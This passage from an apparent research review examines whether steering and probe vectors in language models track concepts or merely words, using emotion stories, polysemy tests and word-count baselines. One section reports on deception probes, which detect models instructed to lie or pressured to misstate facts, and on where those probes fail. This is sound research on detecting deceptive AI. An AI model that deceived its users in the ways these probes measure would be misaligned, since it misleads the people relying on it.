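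The best reading position also depends on the setting. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the best position can change from model to model because chat formats differ in their number of tokens. For steering towards a particular language, *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that averaging over all tokens worked better than reading the last one. This makes sense, because nearly every word of a text reveals its language, while the last token may be a full stop.

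### What an instruction adds

Researchers also use prefixes to train deception probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a model statements such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" as if the model had written them. Each statement appeared twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They trained the probe to predict which instruction had been given from the activations on the statement, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement was true.

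Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, sets of facts, layers and selections of tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, the instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. The small effect of token selection seems to contradict Davarmanesh and colleagues' results, but Natarajan and colleagues averaged over several tokens and measured detection rather than steering. The percentages also depend on the options they compared, which included 57 instruction pairs, many for different kinds of deception, but only three layers.

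The variance figures don't establish Natarajan and colleagues' conclusion that the probes detect an intent to deceive. The statement is the same in both copies, so the probe can use only what the instruction has changed, which includes traces of the words "honest" and "deceptive". A probe that tracked those traces would also depend heavily on the instruction.

Tests on other data are more informative. Across ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers, the standard instruction pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game where the model is instructed to lie, but only 0.374 on questions where the model is under pressure to misstate facts it can otherwise state correctly. An instruction pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the score on those questions to 0.697, but Natarajan and colleagues chose that pair after seeing the results. The single pair they selected on separate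 examples averaged 0.721 across all ten datasets.

Some evidence suggests that the probes track more than the wording of their instructions. Probes trained with instructions about evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies gave strongly correlated scores, even though the instructions describe different acts. But the probes may have something other than deception in common. The standard probe often flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about the Boeing 737 MAX from a model playing a company spokesperson. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies correctly classified that answer as honest.

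One way to separate a concept from the instruction that evokes it is to build the vector with and without the instruction. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, did this for ten human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as achievement and security. They collected 26,334 questions from real conversations, which a model answered with or without an instruction saying that it held a certain value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and the difference of means gave an *intrinsic* vector without the instruction and a *prompted* vector with it. Han and colleagues then projected each vector out of the other to isolate the part unique to each.

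The table shows the effects of steering Qwen2.5 7B with these four vectors. The questionnaire has a six-point scale, and the figures are averages over ten values and five languages. Word variety is the share of two-word sequences in the steered English answers that are distinct.

| Vector | Change in questionnaire score | Word variety | Frequent words, steering towards achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
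| Intrinsic | +1.74 | 0.362 | work, project, high |
| Prompted | +2.21 | 0.342 | achievement, growth, goals |
| Unique to intrinsic | +0.47 | 0.402 | provide, consider, term |
| Unique to prompted | +1.62 | 0.203 | achieve, excellence, goal |

The part that comes only from the instruction still strongly steers the model's questionnaire answers, and it makes the model repeat words that name the value. Han and colleagues found the same tendency when they converted the vectors directly into word scores. The prompted vectors favoured a narrow set of keywords, and the part unique to them also favoured translations, such as the Russian word for "success", so it is not tied to one English spelling. This tendency to name the value is the clearest sign so far that a prefix adds a lexical component to a concept vector.

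The instruction also adds something more general. The difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors was similar for all ten values, with a mean cosine of 0.476. Han and colleagues interpret the common part as a tendency to follow instructions. That is plausible, because a model told to value achievement is following that instruction when its answer expresses achievement.

The part shared by the two vectors is the best candidate for the value itself. When Han and colleagues plotted the ten shared directions, related values lay close together, roughly as in Schwartz's theory. The directions in which the two kinds of vector differed did not follow this arrangement. Still, the names of related values presumably occur in similar texts, so associations between words could produce some of the clustering among the shared directions.

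### Open sentences that stop before the word

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared sources more systematically, changing only the source text and the reading position. The methods for building and adding the vectors, the search over layers and strengths, and the scoring stayed the same. The experiments used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 20 targets: eleven everyday things such as dogs and coffee, seven tones or styles, refusing to answer, and talking nonsense. Each vector came from 16 source texts. The steered model then answered general questions such as "What helps when feeling stuck?", and another model judged whether each answer showed the target and was still readable.

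For an emoji-heavy style, the source could be the instruction and a question, the same prompt followed by an answer full of emojis, or the answer alone. The average success rates were:

| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The answers alone give the weakest vectors, even though they display the behaviour most plainly. The best vectors come from the prompt's last token, just before the model begins to answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering depends mainly on states in which the model is about to produce the behaviour, which they call *execution-boundary* states. The scores are the best over many layers and strengths, but the last token kept a clear lead over the averaged answers when they chose the layer and strength on separate questions.

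To examine such states more directly, they wrote answers that break off just before the target. For "dog", one source gives three complete answers that mention a dog and then an unfinished one: "Before bed, I like to settle down with my". Other versions begin with an instruction to answer with a short sentence about dogs, and some of these leave out the sample answers. Combining the instruction with the sample answers steered best on all three models.

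At the word "my", the model's activation may represent the concept of a dog, or only that the next word is "dog". In either case, the activation must help raise the score of that word. All the source prompts for "dog" lead to the same word, so averaging their activations preserves this effect, while differences between the questions tend to cancel.

The scoring doesn't settle whether the vector tracks the concept or the word. Ye and colleagues describe the aim of entity steering as making the model mention the entity. One answer they count as a success for "cat" recommends "a quiet break with my cat nearby". They reject "cat cat cat", so the vector must leave the model able to write a sentence, but a vector that only favoured the word "cat" wherever it fitted grammatically could pass.

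Sixteen relation tasks provide better evidence that these states can hold more than a single upcoming word. In the antonym task, the source prompts stop just before giving "small" as the opposite of "big", "low" as the opposite of "high", and so on. Averaging over these prompts leaves no single answer in the vector, yet the vector made the model give correct antonyms for other words, so it must carry something about the relation. Vectors from texts that already contained the answer did much worse, but Ye and colleagues also changed the reading position in this comparison, from the last token to an average over tokens.

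They also tested why vectors from finished answers work by projecting a direction taken from the execution-boundary states out of the answer-based vectors. For prompts with answers, average success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 on Gemma, from 0.231 to 0.149 on Llama and from 0.527 to 0.334 on Qwen. The two kinds of vector therefore share a component that affects steering. That component could still represent an upcoming word, because in an answer about dogs the model is also about to write "dog" at some positions.

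### Subtracting the tail

An execution-boundary state also contains information about the question and the unfinished sentence. To remove it, Ye and colleagues use *tail subtraction*. They run the model once on the full prompt and once on its tail, which consists of only the last question and the unfinished answer. Then they subtract one activation from the other at the same final token:

s = h(full) − h(tail)

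In one example, the tail asks what helps you feel less stressed during the week, and the answer begins "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The full prompt puts the instruction and sample answers about dogs before this same tail. The average cosine between the activations for the tail alone and for the full prompt was 0.77 on Gemma, 0.82 on Qwen and 0.55 on Llama. On Gemma and Qwen, then, much of the full prompt's activation had little to do with dogs.

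Tail subtraction greatly improved the success of difference-of-means vectors. On Gemma, success was 0.288 with the positive prompts alone, 0.601 with neutral prompts subtracted, and 0.863 with tail subtraction. The corresponding figures were 0.168, 0.348 and 0.546 for Llama, and 0.406, 0.584 and 0.725 for Qwen.

Suppose a vector has three numbers, which represent the unfinished sentence, the concept of a dog and the coming word "dog". If the full prompt gives (5, 1, 1) and the tail gives (5, 0, 0), subtracting the tail leaves (0, 1, 1), which still contains both the concept and the word. Tail subtraction is a good control for format and topic, but it cannot separate the concept from the word, because the tail prompt lacks the material that makes "dog" the likely next word. To separate them, the subtracted prompt would have to lead to "dog" in another sense, as in "hot dog".

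### Stories

Using stories avoids an explicit instruction at the reading position and spreads the concept over many tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write twelve stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. Because the emotions share topics, subtracting the average over emotions should cancel most of the topics' contribution.

The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so Sofroniew and colleagues removed from them the main directions of variation in neutral text, enough to account for half of the variance. This reduced the fluctuation from token to token, but their main findings also held without this step. The procedure can remove only what varies in neutral text. Anger words are presumably rare there, so a direction for them would probably remain.

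They also checked where in the stories the vectors responded, and found the strongest response in passages that express the emotion or let a reader infer it. This suggests that the vectors don't merely detect the style of the collection. But passages that express an emotion are also the most likely to contain emotion words.

Scherbakov and colleagues vary the stories more widely. For each concept and its antagonist, two language models write stories in five languages and ten genres, with ten different setups, which gives 1,000 stories for the concept and 1,000 for the antagonist. A word from one language can therefore appear in only part of the collection, although its translations may appear in the rest. The vectors also separate concept stories from antagonist stories in languages and genres not used to build them.

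They tested whether the format around the story matters by presenting each story in five ways:

- on its own;
- after a description that names both the concept and its antagonist;
- as a user's message;
- as the assistant's reply to a request for a short story;
- as the assistant's reply to a request that names both concepts.

They always averaged over the story's own tokens, again leaving out the first 50. On Qwen3 8B, the average cosines between vectors from different formats were roughly 0.92 to 0.97. This agrees with the theory, because both stories in a pair have the same format, so its effect largely cancels. A format that differs between the two sides, as in the evaluation-awareness data that Devbunova examined, would not cancel. The story's words are also identical in all five versions, so the agreement does not show whether the vector would remain if the words that reveal the concept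 were masked.

It takes many stories to build a stable vector. With 128 on each side, the median AUROC was already between 0.985 and 0.997, but two independently built vectors still had a cosine of only 0.91 to 0.93. Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors built from eight stories on each side point in quite different directions. Ye and colleagues used only 16 source texts for each target, which may help to explain why finished answers did so badly in their comparison. An average over a few varied answers may be noisy, whereas prompts that all stop just before "dog" put the model in a similar state every time.

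## Experiments that separate the word from its meaning

Since most source contexts contain the concept's name or lead the model to write it, researchers also need texts that have the concept without its words, or the words without the concept. For anger, there are four combinations:

| | Anger words | No anger words |
|---|---|---|
| **Anger** | "I am absolutely furious about this" | A man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund |
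| **No anger** | The runners set a furious pace | A man checks the balance of his daughter's college fund |

The usual data sets compare the top left and bottom right cells. Only examples from the other two cells can distinguish a detector of anger from a detector of anger words.

### Emotional stories without emotion words

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tested emotion probes on 96 stories that never name an emotion. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote the stories to cover eight emotions, including grief, rage and admiration, with three topics per emotion and four stories per topic. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, a photo and a small urn. Each story has a neutral counterpart. For comparison, Keeman used 80 crowdsourced texts with explicit emotion words.

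The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Probes that separated the emotional stories from the neutral ones reached an AUROC of at least 0.999 in every model, and they did so within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. Probes that had to pick out the right emotion among eight did slightly worse on the stories than on the texts with emotion words:

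| Model | AUROC with emotion words | AUROC without | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.999 | 0.933 | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.1% |

Keeman concludes that the models use one mechanism to detect that a text is emotional, which doesn't need emotion words, and a separate one to identify the emotion, which partly relies on them. A single mechanism could also explain the figures. Choosing among eight emotions is harder than telling emotional from neutral text, so a single mechanism would lose accuracy on that task first.

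The results are strong evidence against the idea that the probes only detect emotion words in the input. Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Keeman disabled one layer at a time and counted a layer as critical if accuracy fell by more than 20% without it. In the smallest instruction-tuned model, only one of the 16 attention layers was critical for texts with emotion words, while twelve were critical for the stories. A small model seems to use emotion words as a shortcut and to need more of its layers to work out the emotion without them. The instruction-tuned Gemma model had no critical layer for either kind of text.

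The emotional stories are also more vivid than their neutral counterparts, so a probe could have learned to detect vivid writing. To test this, Keeman wrote 24 neutral texts with as much sensory detail as the emotional stories, on subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats. The probe for the smallest instruction-tuned model classified none of them as emotional. It gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional stories. Before the first layer, where a probe has little more than the words themselves, the average for the neutral texts was 0.32, so the model's processing of context evidently removed most of the confusion. But these texts also leave out conflict, danger and personal relationships, so the probe could still be detecting that somebody is in trouble.

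A more serious difficulty is that Keeman read the activation just before the model writes an emotion word. Every text was placed in a prompt that asks for the emotion, and the activation was read at the colon after "Answer". The probe's direction might therefore represent the coming word rather than the emotion, even when the story contains no emotion words. The probe can't depend on input words alone, because the model must still infer grief from the plate and the urn to prepare the word "grief". Keeman got almost the same result from the smallest instruction-tuned model without the two worked examples in the prompt (0.938 against 0.934), but the model was presumably still about to name an emotion.

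The probes may also have relied on the topics of the stories. Keeman tested whether stories about the same emotion resemble each other across topics, and none of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with only twelve stories per emotion, the tests had at most a 40% chance of detecting differences as small as those observed, so the results are weak evidence either way. In four of the six models, activations also clustered more by story collection (crowdsourced or clinical) than by emotion.

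Probes trained on one collection and tested on the other avoid part of this problem. A probe trained on the crowdsourced texts identified the emotion of the stories with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.94, although its training data did not pair the stories' topics with their emotions. In the opposite direction, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96. The two kinds of text therefore produce similar activations for the same emotion, at least at a position where both lead to the same answer.

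Keeman also used *activation patching*, which means copying an activation from the model's run on one text into its run on another. Here, the first text contained emotion words and the second was a story without them. When both had the same emotion, patching succeeded for 75% to 87.5% of only eight pairs. When the emotions differed, it succeeded for all 17 pairs. Keeman infers that the patch carries a general signal that the text is emotional, which helps the model recognise the story's own emotion. But Keeman also defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the text that supplied the activation. Under that definition, patching rage into a grief story moved the answer towards rage every time, so the patch must have carried either that specific emotion or its name. The result supports the general signal only if success meant naming the story's own emotion.

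### The college-fund pair and the words that remain

The larger collection, *AIPsy-Affect*, has 480 texts. Keeman wrote 192 emotional stories, now with six topics for each emotion, and a neutral counterpart for each story. The other texts are 48 milder versions and 48 vivid but unemotional texts, such as one about a lathe machining brass. Stories about rage cannot contain "furious", "livid", "fury" or phrases such as "lost his temper", and similar bans apply to the other emotions. Keeman checked the stories against lists of emotion words and rewrote any that broke the rules.

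In one of the rage stories, a man has thrown papers across the floor. The statement for his daughter's college fund shows a zero balance, and his brother has signed six withdrawals over nine months, each just under the reporting threshold. The week of the last withdrawal, the brother sat at the man's table and told him to put in more money. The man picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the neutral version, he has sorted the papers on the table. The fund has grown by 4%, his brother co-signed the account when they opened it, and the six transactions are automatic deposits. He picks up the phone to look at the account, then goes back to a spreadsheet. Both versions have the same characters and objects, and they are nearly the same length, at 82 and 81 words.

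Keeman argues that any representation that distinguishes the two versions can't be relying on emotion keywords. This is correct, but the versions also differ in words that don't name emotions. "Thrown", "zero" and "withdrawal" appear only in the angry version, and "deposits" and "grown" only in the neutral one. If words for loss recur throughout the emotional stories, a difference-of-means vector will partly encode those words.

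Keeman's own checks show that such words matter. VADER, a sentiment analyser that relies mainly on a word list, gave the emotional stories lower scores than the neutral ones (p = 1.76 × 10⁻¹⁰). According to the test statistic, the emotional story scored higher in 11,500.5 of the 36,864 (192 × 192) possible pairs of an emotional and a neutral story, counting ties as half. It therefore scored lower in about 69% of pairs, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69.

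A classifier that takes context into account, a small neural network trained on Reddit comments with emotion labels, did only a little better. On average, it gave the emotional stories a 0.44 probability of being emotional, compared with 0.29 for the milder versions and 0.24 for the neutral ones. The same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.73 for emotional against neutral stories.

Keeman replies that VADER responds to the situation, not to leaked emotion words. Of 441 strongly positive or negative words that it matched in the texts, none names an emotion. The most frequent include "hand", "block", "clean" and "wrong", and "death" and "died" each appear eight times. The scores also tend to have the wrong sign. Stories about amazement, which Keeman counts as positive, had a median score of −0.45, while stories about rage had a median of +0.04. A separate list of emotion-related words matched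 6.0% of the words in the emotional stories and 7.1% in the neutral ones, and its matches barely differed between the eight emotions.

This reply shows that the stories don't name their emotions, but a probe might still need only individual words to separate emotional from neutral stories. It could do so if words like "died" and "wrong" are more common in the emotional stories, even though rage scores higher than amazement. VADER's list was also fixed in advance, so a word counter fitted to these stories might do better.

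Words such as "died" are harder to remove than words such as "furious", because a death is often the reason a story is sad, and removing every word for loss would leave no sad story. A researcher can instead use the same words in the neutral texts, for example by writing that a phone died during a meeting. A vector that still separated the sad texts from the neutral ones would have to reflect how the words combine.

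The Reddit classifier was much worse at naming the emotion. It was right for 5.2% of the stories, compared with 82.5% of a control set with emotion words. Random guessing among its seven categories would be right 14.3% of the time. The classifier scored lower because it answered "disgust" for most kinds of story, as if it had detected only that something was unpleasant. This is good evidence that the stories lack the cues an ordinary emotion classifier relies on, but it doesn't show that the emotion can't be identified from the text. The probes in the earlier experiment did identify it, although they had the advantage of being trained on stories from the same collection.

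Keeman points out further weaknesses. Stories about loathing sometimes use dehumanising language, such as calling a child a "scheduling problem", which may be associated with disgust even when no word for disgust appears. Stories about admiration may be more interesting than their neutral versions. All the texts are in English and the third person. One person wrote them all, so that writer's habits could differ between the emotional and neutral versions. When Keeman tested the first 96 stories, no independent readers had confirmed which emotions they evoke.

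*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) asked two small open models to write nine stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion, then built vectors from the stories. The main axis of variation among the vectors correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, at up to 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other, compared with 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pleasantness axis therefore probably doesn't depend on naming the emotion in the source texts, although the models may not always have followed the instruction. The correlation is weak evidence about individual vectors because, as Sofroniew and colleagues note, the emotion words alone might give a similar arrangement.

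### Scenarios and changing numbers

Sofroniew and colleagues tested their vectors on twelve user messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In the message for "desperate", the user has been unemployed for 18 months, has no savings left and has just received an eviction notice. In the message for "sad", the user's dog has died. The researchers measured the vectors' activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before Claude's reply, and the vector for the intended emotion was generally strongly active. The vectors came from separate stories, so they couldn't have been fitted to these scenarios.

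Some of the messages contain emotional language. The user feels "grateful" in the message for "loving", says "I feel terrible" in the one for "guilty", and ends the one for "angry" with "I want to scream". The readings also reflect more than the user's situation. The "loving" vector responded to all twelve messages, including one about a break-in, which Sofroniew and colleagues attribute to Claude's tendency to reply with sympathy. A high reading for "sad" could likewise come partly from the condolences Claude is about to write.

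Their stricter test keeps every word of the message and changes only a number. One template is "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", where X ranges from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion vector readings changed with the number.

They then examined one such change layer by layer. A user writes that they feel great, have just taken some Tylenol, and would like help getting more. The dose is 1,000 mg in one version and 8,000 mg in the other. At the digit that differs, the reading for "terrified" doesn't clearly differ between the two versions in early layers. In later layers, it is higher for the larger dose, and the gap is largest at the colon before the reply. The user sounds equally cheerful in both versions, so the vector isn't following the mood of the words.

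Changing only the number rules out many of the explanations that could account for the results from the story collections. The two versions have the same topic, format, length and vocabulary, including any situational words. A detector that added up a fixed contribution from each word could produce the difference only through the digits, and the early layers show no sign of that, so the model must have combined the number with the drug and the unit.

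One remaining possibility is that the reading rises with any large number. To address this, Scherbakov and colleagues repeated the test in three open models with Tylenol, ibuprofen and cough syrup, adding one control in which a step count rises and another with a random direction. But they displayed vectors chosen for their strong responses, so these examples don't show how a typical vector behaves.

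The gap may also reflect the words of the coming reply, because an answer about an overdose will use words such as "emergency". This could explain much of the gap at the colon. It explains the gap within the user's message less convincingly, because the words that follow are the same in both versions, although the model may still predict different ones.

The test also doesn't identify which concept the vector represents. A higher dose means more danger, more urgency and more need for a doctor, and a vector for any of these would activate more strongly as the dose rises. The result shows that the "terrified" vector responds to the meaning of the message. To show that it responds to fear in particular, a researcher would need messages in which danger and fear don't occur together, such as one about a person who calmly accepts a risk.

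### Emotion words without the emotion

In the opposite test, the word is present but the concept is absent. The simplest way to do this is with negation. Sofroniew and colleagues compared messages in which a user reports feeling an emotion with messages in which the user reports not feeling it. In early layers, the matching vector's reading at the emotion word was similarly positive for both. In late layers, the reading stayed high for the affirmed emotion but fell almost to zero for the negated one. Here too, the vectors follow the word more closely in early layers than in late ones, which supports using a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, as they did for most of their experiments.

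Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt the 171 emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B. When a document contained a vector's own emotion word, the highest reading fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. This is some evidence that the vectors are not pure word detectors, which would be expected to peak there far more often. However, at least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens that express no concept by themselves. Attention can carry information about a word to later tokens, so a peak elsewhere may still depend on the word.

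Inserting words into unrelated text directly tests whether a feature depends on those words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines sparse-autoencoder features that seem to respond to reasoning. For each combination of model, layer and data set, the researchers took the 100 best candidates and inserted the tokens that most strongly activate each one into text without reasoning. This caused a statistically significant rise in activation for 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. The average rise was between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations.

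These percentages include features that responded only weakly, so they don't mean that up to 90% of the features detect only words. If the inserted tokens are words such as "therefore", they may also make a text look slightly more like reasoning. Even so, researchers who had chosen these features by comparing texts with and without reasoning would have greatly overestimated how many track reasoning itself. This experiment tests whether the words are sufficient to produce a response, whereas stories without emotion words test whether they are necessary. A vector that responds to both the word and the situation would fail the first test and pass the second.

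### One word with two meanings

Ambiguous words allow researchers to vary word and meaning independently. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct senses, such as "bank", and sentences in which people had labelled the sense. They compared the model's activations on four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
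|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | A word and its synonym | Two unrelated words |

They measured activations at the word in question, for individual units (neurons) in the small network that transforms each token within a layer. If the model represented only meaning, synonyms would have similar activations and the two senses of "bank" would not. If it represented only words, the reverse would be true.

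In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, two senses of one word were more similar than two words with one sense. In Llama 2 70B, the average cosine was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the balance as

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − both different)

Suppose that sharing a word adds L to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds M, and the two effects add up, which the paper's checks suggest is roughly true. Then R = (L − M) / (L + M), and the word's share of the total effect is (1 + R) / 2. For the 70B model, R was 0.45, so the word accounts for about 72% of the effect and the meaning for about 28%. In GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from 87% to about 65%.

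The word therefore matters less in later layers, but it remained the larger influence at every layer in every model. Some of its lead may come from the design of the experiment. Synonyms seldom mean exactly the same thing, which makes the effect of meaning look smaller than it is. The activations also come from the position of the word itself, where its identity should be strongest. A vector averaged over the tokens of a story, or taken from a token after it, should contain less of any one word. The result is a stronger reason for caution about vectors built from a single noun, such as those in studies of concept injection.

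Most of the word's influence seems to be present before the first layer, where GPT-2's token vectors already give R = 0.71. Ait Hou and Hwa point out that R rises at the first layer in all the models that predict the next word, and conclude that the models do more than inherit the effect from the token vectors. But the increase is small, 0.02 for GPT-2 and about 0.10 for Llama 2 13B, and R then falls well below its starting value.

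The problem persists in sparse autoencoders. Depending on the layer, 18% to 36% of the features that are active for an ambiguous word respond about equally to both of its senses. Increasing the number of features in GPT-2's autoencoder from 32,000 to 128,000 made almost no difference. A feature can treat both senses alike without identifying the word, although Ait Hou and Hwa describe such features as encoding the word's form. Their most striking example can't identify which word is present, because it treats both senses alike for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs.

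Their tests on neurons gave clearer results. In most models, less than 1% of neurons responded very differently to the two senses. In GPT-2, a probe that used only these neurons identified the sense 91.1% of the time, compared with 41.9% for a probe that used neurons whose responses didn't depend on the sense. Probes on either group identified the word about 85% of the time. Information about the word was therefore spread more widely than information about its sense, which was concentrated in a few neurons.

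Filtering out the neurons that ignore word sense brought small practical gains, but it requires sentences with sense labels. On a standard test of telling senses apart, GPT-2's most sense-selective neurons reached 89.8% accuracy, against 88.3% for all neurons and 83.6% for those that ignore sense. Ait Hou and Hwa also used ROME, a method that edits a model's weights to change a particular fact, to change the model's prediction for one sense of a word while leaving the other sense alone. Restricting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised the selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540, a statistically reliable improvement (p = 0.002).

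They also looked for a removable set of directions that carried the word's influence. For 62 words, they subtracted the average activation of a synonym from that of the word, then found the main directions among these differences. Removing 20 directions, less than 1% of the total, reduced R from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia-1B, and removing 50 made it negative. They report that this lowered the similarity of synonyms, but their figures for the gap are consistent only with a rise. One would also expect a rise, because removing the differences between synonyms makes them more alike. The same operation might remove a name from a concept vector, provided that these differences reflect only the word and no nuance of meaning.

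### Giving a familiar word a new meaning

A text can also redefine a word. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) adapts the Stroop test from psychology, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word and find it harder when the word names another colour. In Wang's version, a prompt states that "doctor" means "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor". The correct answer is "forest", but the familiar meaning suggests "hospital". A control prompt is identical except that it replaces "doctor" with a word that has only weak associations, such as "class". Since "forest" and "hospital" are the candidate answers in both prompts, any difference in the results must come from the redefined word.

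The score is the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the familiar one:

S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

Interference is the score with the control word minus the score with the familiar word. In one prompt, a small instruction-tuned Gemma model scored 16.78 with the control word "class", which made "forest" about 19 million times as likely as "hospital". With the familiar word "doctor", it scored 8.03 and the ratio was about 3,000, so the interference was 8.75. The model still followed the definition with "doctor", but the old association greatly reduced its preference for the new answer, which a test that checked only the answer would have missed.

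Wang used 176 items, four ways of wording each prompt and an average over six control words. All eleven models showed interference, with averages between 1.31 and 2.71. In terms of probability, the familiar word typically reduced the advantage of the correct answer by a factor of between 4 and 15. The size of the effect depended on the kind of redefinition:

| Redefinition | Example | Average interference |
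|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | 1.16 |
| Technical meaning | "thread" means "process" | 2.54 |
| Another existing sense | "jaguar" means "car" | 2.66 |
| Arbitrary | "doctor" means "forest" | 3.97 |

If the old meaning causes the interference, a stronger association should cause more of it. Wang measured the association by asking the models for a related word without any redefinition. For three kinds of redefinition, a stronger preference for the familiar answer predicted more interference, even after allowing for word frequency, model size and other differences. There was no clear relationship for opposites. Wang also asked for a synonym instead of a related word in those prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

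Wang then used activation patching to find out which activations could undo the interference, testing only opposites in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. In a prompt that defines "small" as "big" and asks for a synonym of "small", Wang replaced the activations at "small" in the definition, at "big", and at "small" in the question with those from the control prompt. Recovery is the share of the lost preference that returns, where 0 means none of it and 1 means all of it.

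Patching all three words gave an average recovery of 0.92 to 1.06. At the same layer, patching only the two occurrences of "small" gave 0.59 to 0.89. The word "big" is the same in both prompts, so its activation can differ only because of the words around it. The gain from patching it shows that a familiar word changes activations at other positions in a way that influences the answer. Ignoring the token where a word cue appears can therefore leave some of the cue's effect in place.

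When Wang took the activation for "big" from a different item and kept the other two patches, recovery fell in all 142 cases and was negative on average in every model. The wrong activation lowered the score of the correct answer much more than that of the familiar answer. Wang acknowledges that the patch may just have replaced "big" with a word like "cold", because the other item usually has a different word in that place. This would be a simpler explanation than the loss of the link between a word and its new meaning.

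The study measures answer probabilities, not concept vectors, so it is only indirect evidence about them. But its prompts would suit a direct test. A researcher could build a vector for medicine and read it at the second "doctor", after the prompt has defined the word as "forest". A reading as high as in an ordinary sentence about doctors would suggest that the vector follows the word, while a reading as low as the one for "class" would suggest that it follows the meaning.

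## Text-only baselines and statistical controls

Stories that separate a concept from its words take effort to write, and even careful ones contain some words associated with the concept, such as "zero" and "withdrawal" in the story about the college fund. A researcher can also use existing texts and measure with a text-only baseline how well their words alone identify the concept. If word counts separate angry texts from neutral ones as well as the activations do, the experiment has not shown that the activations add anything to the word counts.

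If a word-count baseline performs as well as the model's activations, the test cannot tell whether the model tracks the concept or only the words. One person could rank twenty novels by sadness after reading them and another by counting the deaths, and the two rankings might agree. A better result from the activations is more informative because it shows that they add something to the word counts, but that could be word order, grammar or knowledge of the world rather than the concept.

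### Word counts as rival concept vectors

Gangloff made this comparison in every experiment with mathematical concept vectors. The study covers 201 concepts, including 101 structures such as groups and rings, 35 techniques such as induction, and 18 specific objects such as the integers. Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. Gangloff told it not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts name it anyway. The concept vectors come from four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each vector is the average activation at the last token of the concept's texts, minus the average over all concepts.

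The rival vectors use *TF-IDF*, a standard way of weighting words. A term, here a word or a pair of neighbouring words, gets a high weight if it occurs often in the text and in few other texts:

weight = (1 + log n) × (1 + log((1 + N) / (1 + d)))

Here n is the number of times the term occurs in the text, d is the number of texts that contain it, and N is the total number of texts. Among 9,999 texts, a term that occurs once in the text has a weight of about 5.6 if 99 texts contain it and about 1.7 if 4,999 do. Gangloff left out very common words such as "the" and compressed each list of weights to 512 numbers with latent semantic analysis. This method places two texts close together if their terms tend to occur in the same texts, even if the two share no terms. The remaining steps are the same as for activations.

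The table gives the AUROC for separating texts about one concept from all other texts, averaged over concepts. The activation figures cover the four models and the layers that separate concepts best.

| What represents the text | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Starting vector of the last token | 0.49–0.50 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.72–0.79 |
| Average of the tokens' starting vectors | 0.90–0.91 |
| Average activation over all tokens | 0.95–0.97 |
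| Word statistics | 0.98 |

Word statistics do best, but much of their lead over the usual concept vectors comes from the reading position. Word statistics cover the whole text, while the usual vectors are read only at the last token, which is often a full stop. Averaging the activations over all tokens nearly closes the gap, but this is not evidence that the activations capture anything beyond words. The average of the input embeddings, which no layer has processed yet, is a kind of word count and already reaches 0.90.

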